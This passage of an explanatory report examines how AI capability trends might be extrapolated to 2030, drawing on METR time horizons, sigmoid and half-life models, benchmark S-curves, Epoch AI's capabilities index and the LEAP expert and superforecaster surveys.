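The meaning of a time horizon becomes unclear well before then. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most projects of that length involve other people, but none of METR's original tasks required going back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer.

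The same note gives a reason growth might become faster than exponential. An AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If developers are going to build such a system, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. METR has little data on when or how sharply that would happen.

### Has growth already begun to level off?

Growth in task length could also slow. The early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks almost exactly like exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. On their curve, the number of minutes the horizon gains each month peaked on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

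Their curve has the form

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × date + δ₂))),

where γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches but never reaches. At the turning point the exponent is zero, so h is γ/2. The ceiling must therefore be twice the horizon at the turning point. On METR's original tasks, which the authors used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A curve that passes between them in early June is at about 100 minutes, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

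Models quickly exceeded that ceiling. METR had already measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks in December 2025, though the 15 models in the fit don't include it. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, too wide to show on its own that models had passed the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the revised tasks, on which recent models tend to do better. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% with the revision, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage only lifts it to about five hours. Opus 4.6 exceeds that even without the public tasks, and Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is at least three times as high, so the horizon did not level off after a turning point in June 2025.

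The sigmoid had looked like a good fit partly because of how Ge and colleagues scored it. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They measured errors in minutes, so a curve can miss GPT-4's five-minute horizon by a factor of ten and barely raise the average, while a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon raises it a lot. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which makes equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

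They also say that they are not offering a forecast. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their concern about fragility is reasonable. METR doesn't fit a sigmoid because it sees no sign of slowing and because, without such a sign, small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, METR's data cannot rule out a turning point in 2027 or 2028.

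Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which the later readings do not refute so easily. It treats the horizon as the product of successive technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the quality of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through problems step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the product growing. In the paper's fit, the turning point is November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The paper proves, for a simplified version, that growth is exponential before the first turning point, slows in stages between the first and the last, and then stops.

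This version does make a testable prediction. If the dates are right, the horizon can grow to little more than twice its June 2026 level unless a third technology arrives. Reasoning has reached half its final value at its turning point, so the bracket in the formula can at most double afterwards, and base models, 18 months past their own turning point, should have little left to add. The November results suggest continued growth, but the change of tasks and the 16-hour limit on the old ones prevent a clean comparison with the spring. A third technology could also keep the horizon rising without contradicting the model. A forecast for 2031 then depends on whether researchers will keep finding advances as large as reasoning, and past horizons are poor evidence for that.

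### A tenfold longer task is not always tenfold harder

Progress may not be steady even if the trend in task length continues perfectly. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' successes and failures on it, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

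They found that difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

Leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Some of the fast growth since 2023 therefore required relatively little improvement in the models. The horizon kept growing quickly after models passed 30 minutes, when one might have expected growth to slow. It doubled about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, a year later. Unless errors in the top readings explain this, progress in 2025 was faster than it looks on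 the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model does not use release dates, and the growth appears only when the estimated horizons are plotted against time. They question what it means to multiply the horizon by a given factor. METR's original collection has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether the doublings from a week to a month, or from a month to a year, are as hard as earlier ones. A five-year increase by a factor of 16,000 is 14 doublings, nearly all of them beyond 30 hours.

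### How much shorter is the horizon when the work has to be right?

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

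p = 2^(−t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model that succeeds half the time on a one-day task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-day task. The horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon comes out at about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon at a seventh and the 99% horizon at a seventieth.

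For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. If the rate of mistakes halves every seven months, the horizons at every level of reliability double every seven months, so they all grow by the same factor over five years. The 99% horizon would then reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of 131 days, the delay would be a little over two years.

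The data only loosely fit Ord's formula, which puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close enough to a third given the noise. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only a little over one hour, while the formula would give almost four. Much of this gap seems to arise because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR experimentally counted those failures as successes, the horizons became 9 hours and just over 2 hours, and the ratio returned to about a quarter.

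A stronger reason to doubt the half-life is that models tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. On tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If failure were random, with even odds on every attempt, only a few tasks in a hundred would have the same result every time. Ord notes that some tasks may simply be harder per minute than others. His formula is useful for averages, but an employer who learns which tasks a model can do may find it much more reliable on those tasks than the formula suggests.

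Ord also compared models with people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. If they made mistakes at a constant rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may mean that people are better at catching and repairing their own mistakes. Or it may only be a result of pooling strong and weak workers, since the strong ones account for most of the success on long tasks.

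No one can yet test the formula at 99%. METR estimates that a test would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, nearly all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would fail them and the measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Does software stand for other work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople circulating the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a claim METR doesn't make. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge built up over months, and their results are hard to score. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy and found that models did worse on the messier tasks. But models improved at a similar rate on the messier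 and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

METR has found that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Growth on these screen-based tasks also looks exponential. If their horizons grow as fast as software horizons have since 2023, they are about two to two and a half years behind. Physical work is further behind. METR's note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

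The best evidence from actual jobs comes from OpenAI, which tracks how often its coding agents complete its researchers' tasks. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own", 2026). The agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varies with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

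These figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, whereas METR reportedly measured a working week. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

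Part of the gap may come from which people the AI is compared with. When METR gave outside contractors some problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. AI performance matched what one would expect from the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. Forty hours for a contractor would be roughly two to eight hours for a maintainer, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. This conversion is based on a small set of problems, but it shows that both results can be right.

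The rate of growth is harder to determine. OpenAI's agents now do better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they can handle at that level of success has more than doubled in about eight months. This is compatible with METR's long-run trend. Naam's slower rate is for 80% success and covers only four months. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could distort either comparison.

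In its November update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made their largest recent gains by training models on problems where a computer can check the answer. They cannot easily do the same for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether a choice was good. METR has not yet measured a doubling time for work that calls for judgement, so there is no trend to extend to 2031.

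## What do test scores predict for 2030?

A time horizon sums up results on many different tasks as one length of time. A forecaster who wants to know about a particular field, such as mathematics or biology, can instead extend the scores on a benchmark from that field. Since scores stop at 100%, forecasters usually fit the kind of S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons, with the ceiling set at 1:

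s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, t is the date, t₀ is the date on which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. The same equation can take the form

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On that scale the S-curve is a straight line, and two scores are enough to draw it.

### Why early scores give unreliable dates

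Suppose the best model gets 2 questions right on a 100-question test one year and 4 the next. The S-curve through those scores reaches 95% about 8.6 years after the second test. If the second score had been 3, the wait would be 15.4 years, and if it had been 6, the wait would be 5 years, so a few lucky guesses can move the date by a decade.

Now suppose the scores were 40 and 55. The curve would reach 95% after 4.5 years, or after 4.9 years if the second score were 54 and 3.9 years if it were 57. The same small differences now move the date by only a year, because one extra right answer hardly changes the odds when a model already gets half the questions right.

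The forecaster also has to choose the top and bottom of the curve. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25%, so the curve should start there. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model will score below 100%, and a curve that rises to 100% will be too high near the end.

### Epoch AI's predictions for 2030

For its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI fitted S-curves to the best score on each benchmark over time, after rescaling the scores so that chance performance counted as zero. The curves are based only on the date, not on computing power or data. Epoch AI fitted them only for benchmarks on which models had already begun to improve, and it regards the results as a minimum for what AI will be able to do.

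| Benchmark | Task | When models should solve it on the 2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in public software projects | 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Research-engineering problems that take a person about eight hours | 2027 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics up to expert level, with answers that are easy to check | As early as 2027 |
| PoseBusters | Predict how a small molecule binds to a protein | Within a few years |
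| ProtocolQA | Answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | By 2030, with large uncertainty |

Epoch AI concludes from these trends that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer difficult questions about biology protocols. Predicting useful work from test scores requires further assumptions. Almost all SWE-bench problems involve changes to only one or two files, and each comes with a test that shows whether the fix works. Epoch AI expects a correspondingly modest gain in scientists' productivity, of 10% to 20% or more on work outside the laboratory.

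The mathematics prediction came true early. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had since replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Even so, few forecasters would have predicted such a large rise in 14 months.

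AI also advanced at proving substantial new theorems without help, a task for which no benchmark trend gave a date. In 2025 Epoch AI saw no measurable progress towards this, though it thought AI might do it before 2030. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If a good share of the manuscripts hold up, AI reached this ability years before 2030.

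The software prediction is harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The benchmark did stop being useful in 2026, but partly because of faulty tests and leaked problems.

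The dates projected for the biology tests have not yet arrived. Epoch AI was least sure of its curves for biology, because progress there depends partly on laboratory data that is slow and expensive to collect.

### A forecast in two steps

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to get around the shortage of scores on new benchmarks. Instead of going straight from date to score, they first predicted a model's general ability and then used that to predict its score:

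ability = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m × ability + n)))

They fitted the straight line to leading models only, but fitted the S-curve to every available model, assuming that weak and strong models follow the same relation between ability and score. Under that assumption, older and smaller models help determine the lower part of the curve.

They tried two measures of general ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which models it beats. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

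The researchers tested the method by sorting 38 models by release date, fitting the equations to the earlier ones and predicting the later ones' scores on six benchmarks. For leading models, the typical error (the root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points with Elo and 8.2 with PC-1, compared with 12.5 when scores were predicted directly from the date. Using Elo or PC-1 as an intermediate step therefore helped, but some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts several years ahead would be.

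They used Elo for their real forecasts because more of the leading models had a rating. They also made separate forecasts for models with a few basic tools and for models in the best software built around them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools they gave it and 62% with the best published software.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, basic tools | Forecast for January 2026, best tools | Date of a high score, with 95% interval |
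|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best tools. With basic tools, the forecast date for a 90% score was January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 on Cybench.

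The SWE-bench forecast for January 2026 was fairly good. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported a score of 80.9% in November 2025, six points below the forecast for the best tools. That gap is smaller than the typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from reasoning models, but this one was slightly too high, perhaps because of the faulty tests. If a sixth of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions, the curve should level off near 84%, not 100%.

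The evidence for RE-Bench is only indirect. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, longer than the benchmark's eight-hour problems. This suggests that models were near expert level on such problems by the forecast date or earlier, though a time horizon is not a RE-Bench score. The forecast was too vague to be much use for planning, since its interval covered nearly eight years.

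### What would another 70 points on the ECI mean?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a general ability score of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

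A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. The original work used scores from about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, if a 2023 model and a 2024 model were both tested on one benchmark, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model on a harder one, all three can be placed on one scale. The ECI fixes its units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

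Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year after April 2024. In a small test, the trend fitted to models released up to June 2026 predicted a score of 165 for the start of September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra came out that week and scored 167, within that range, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

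At 14 or 15 points a year, the best score would rise by another 70 to 75 points in five years, from GPT-6 Astra's 167 to between 237 and 242 in September 2031. That is about 1.7 to 1.8 times the 41-point rise in the three and a half years since March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126. It is also roughly equal to the 71-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023, which scores 96.

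If the trend holds, the best models of 2031 should get nearly full marks on most of today's benchmarks, including ones on which current models do badly. Their score on the scale would not show which jobs they could do, or how reliably. A 14-point gain near the top may also not equal the same gain lower down, because the spacing depends on the shape of the S-curve and on which benchmarks people have written.

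A single number also hides uneven progress. A model that improved a lot at programming but not at all at biology could get the same score as one that improved moderately at both. Tuning models to particular tests can also inflate the ECI.

### Has progress accelerated?

The five-year figure depends on whether 14 points a year is the right rate to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines this with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an Epoch AI index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs.

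For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to past data, including a single straight line, a pair of lines with different slopes, an exponential, and a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a certain date. It then compared how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

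The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the data best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so Epoch AI might have missed an acceleration.

The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. The measures also overlap, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. Their agreement is good evidence that AI progress has sped up on easily checked problems, but much weaker evidence that it has sped up in general.

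A projection can quickly go wrong when the rate of progress changes. Models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 ECI points a year. Extending their trend from September 2024 gives a score of about 144 for June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The projection was too low by about 18 points, or three years of progress at the old rate.

Over five years, a gain of 6 points a year comes to 30 points, and a gain of 14 points a year comes to 70. The 40-point difference is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If the 14-point rate doubled again halfway through the five years, the total gain would be 105 points. Past data aren't enough to tell which of these to expect. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fitted each measure about equally well, and it tested none of them more than 12 months ahead.

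If AI progress accelerates again, the change should show up quickly in test scores. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. That would help people revise a projection soon after it began to fail, but not make a better one in advance.

### What happens when a benchmark runs out?

Once models score close to 100%, an S-curve stays flat even if the models keep improving. FrontierMath's hardest tier could measure how fast AI was improving in 2025 and most of 2026, but it can't measure how much better at mathematics the models of 2031 will be than those of 2026. Surveys that ask people to predict scores on a particular benchmark have the same problem if models reach the maximum before the forecast date.

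New benchmarks are getting harder to write. In the May 2026 newsletter *RIP classic reasoning benchmarks. What's next?*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that designers must now give up at least one of four familiar features: questions in text alone, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than the models. Some hard tests remain. In July, Epoch AI had leading models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models did not improve with practice and scored far below expert players. But forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from a test on which models make no progress, so they can't use it to predict a date either.

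Measures without a fixed maximum avoid part of the problem. METR can keep extending the time horizon as long as it can find longer tasks and people to do them. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they compare models only with one another. The ECI has no maximum either, but researchers can estimate a high score only with benchmarks that models of that ability still partly fail. Measuring an ECI near 240 in 2031 will require tests much harder than those GPT-6 Astra has already saturated.

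## What do panels of experts and forecasters expect by 2030?

Extending a trend means assuming that whatever drove it will continue. Survey respondents can allow for a shortage of money or chips, or for a new method, and can estimate dates for events that no benchmark covers. However, survey results depend heavily on who answers and the exact wording of the questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, one of the most thorough of these surveys, in June 2025. It sends panelists new questions about once a month and finished the tenth round, or wave, in July 2026. Because the institute keeps surveying the same people, it can tell whether they have changed their minds. If a survey has new respondents each time, its results may shift just because different people answered.

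### Who sits on LEAP?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three survey waves. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The institute wanted the experts policymakers were most likely to consult. It approached highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff at policy institutes, and people who had written top-rated conference papers or worked on leading models. Invitees could recommend others. The institute recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them. Most of the public panelists had already worked on the institute's longer studies, so they are probably more attentive than typical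 survey respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute's full list of candidates had 4,013 names, not counting those recommended later, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. Among industry candidates, 3.5% did. Participation also varies from wave to wave. *Wave 2* (2025) is based on answers from 277 experts.

About 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, many of whose members work on the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to answers from over-represented groups and more to those from under-represented ones, and the results hardly changed. That is reassuring about Effective Altruism, but less so about the labs, because the lab employees who responded may not think like their colleagues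 who didn't, and weighting can't correct for that.

LEAP's main strength is how carefully its respondents answer. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panelists usually give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, and the institute pays more for accurate forecasts. That payment is probably a weaker incentive on questions about 2030, because the institute can't score those answers for years.

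### Forecasts for 2030

The table shows experts' median forecasts for 2030. Most come from the first three waves, in 2025. The data centre forecast comes from Wave 4, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in November and December 2025 and described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Measure | Starting value | Experts' median for 2030 | Factor |
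|---|---|---|---|
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% | 4.4x |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 7% | 7x |
| Adults who turn to AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 2.5x |
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | 74x |
| World capacity of very large data centres | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW | 2.6x |

Most of these factors are far smaller than the 250,000x that current trends imply for effective compute. They measure how widely people use AI or how much infrastructure it needs, and four of the five are percentages, which cannot exceed 100. The factor for self-driving cars is large mainly because there were so few at the start.

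For the question about working hours, the institute had shown panelists a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study that later raised its estimate. An expert who answered 18% was therefore predicting a ninefold rise, not a 4.4x one. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%, so even the cautious end of the forecast was 4.5 times the value panelists had been shown.

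Forecasts of test scores are closer to forecasts of capability, and AI has quickly exceeded them. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more, which the institute counts as saturation. A year or so later, GPT-6 Astra saturated the harder fourth tier, so it has very probably passed 75% on the easier tiers too, about four years earlier than the median expert expected.

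The Wave 4 panelists did no better with LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of 15 difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 33% at the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That meant solving only five problems, so a little luck could have made a large difference. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The quarter of superforecasters who expected the fastest progress had forecast a score of at least 60% by 2030.

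The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Across all the questions, about half of the variation comes from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

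### When will AI handle a full day's work?

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists answered a question about METR's time horizon, giving the year they expected a model to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

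All three dates are later than METR's trend suggests. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. That would happen in November 2026 at the rate since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days), or in February 2027 at the slower rate since 2019.

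Models may therefore be very near the threshold or already past it. If GPT-6 Astra really has a 50% horizon of a working week, its 80% horizon could be about 4 to 10 hours. The low end assumes that the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, and the high end assumes about a quarter, as for some other models. An expert who was thinking of ordinary software work had better reasons to answer 2030. OpenAI's agents still complete only 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks.

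### A demanding definition of AGI

The AGI question in the same wave sets a much higher bar. A commercially available system counts as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that met this standard for accountants, programmers and translators but not for trial lawyers would not count.

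The institute also gave the panel the job of deciding whether such a system exists. The median expert sees an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to leave out the "if" condition. Taking the condition into account, experts' answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because they combine the median answers to two questions, and those medians may come from different people. They imply an overall median in the late 2050s and a chance of well under 20% by 2030.

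Even with such a late date, AI could be very capable by 2030. The same panel expects it to handle eight-hour software tasks by about then. Most of the time between the two dates is for AI to master the hardest occupations and the last tasks within them, and for the panel to agree that it has mastered them all.

### How much did panelists change their minds?

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, about how much AI would matter to society by 2040. Answers were on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their impact. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

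Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The most common answer among superforecasters shifted from level 7 to level 8. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

The averages rose slightly, but individuals moved in both directions. About 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

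That is a modest change, given that the longest measured time horizon grew from about three and a half hours to at least 16 hours over the same period. The reason is probably that many panelists doubt that better test results will change society quickly. It is unlikely that they had already expected fast progress, because their forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench were low. The question also concerns 2040, so a panelist could decide that AI was two years ahead of schedule and still have little reason to change their answer.

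### Does LEAP give rapid progress a 23% chance?

LEAP's most quoted figure for 2030 comes from a question about three scenarios, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. It can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The scenarios describe what AI could do at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it.

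Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The average expert gave 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which left 49% for moderate progress. When Murphy and colleagues first published the results, they described these figures as the chances that the world would most resemble each scenario, which they had not asked for.

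Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then showed with worked examples how different the two numbers can be. In simplified form, the share that a panelist should expect is

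expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b is the share who would choose it anyway. Suppose p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%. The expected share is then 36%, well above the panelist's real estimate of the chance. The calculation also works in reverse. If a panelist answered 23% and assumed that a was 90% and b was 10%, the chance behind that answer was 16%. If b was 20%, it was only 4%.

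Replacing the 23% with one of these lower numbers would be a mistake, because nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread the question. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted a share of votes, so the published average mixes the two.

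The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the panel's votes will give it a result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings and that the criticism had no large effect on the results. These points are reasonable, but only a few of the report's 18 questions, including this one, were about AI progress in general. titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario and adding a separate question about the votes for scoring.

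The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on the panel's verdict, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the answers are probabilities. They still combine a belief about AI with a belief about how other panelists will judge it.

### How slow was the slow scenario?

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots in some homes that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. People who expected no progress had no scenario close to their view, and calling this one "slow" might have led others to treat it as a cautious minimum. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could choose the slow scenario as the best match even if they expected less than it described, and that some people thought AI had already reached it.

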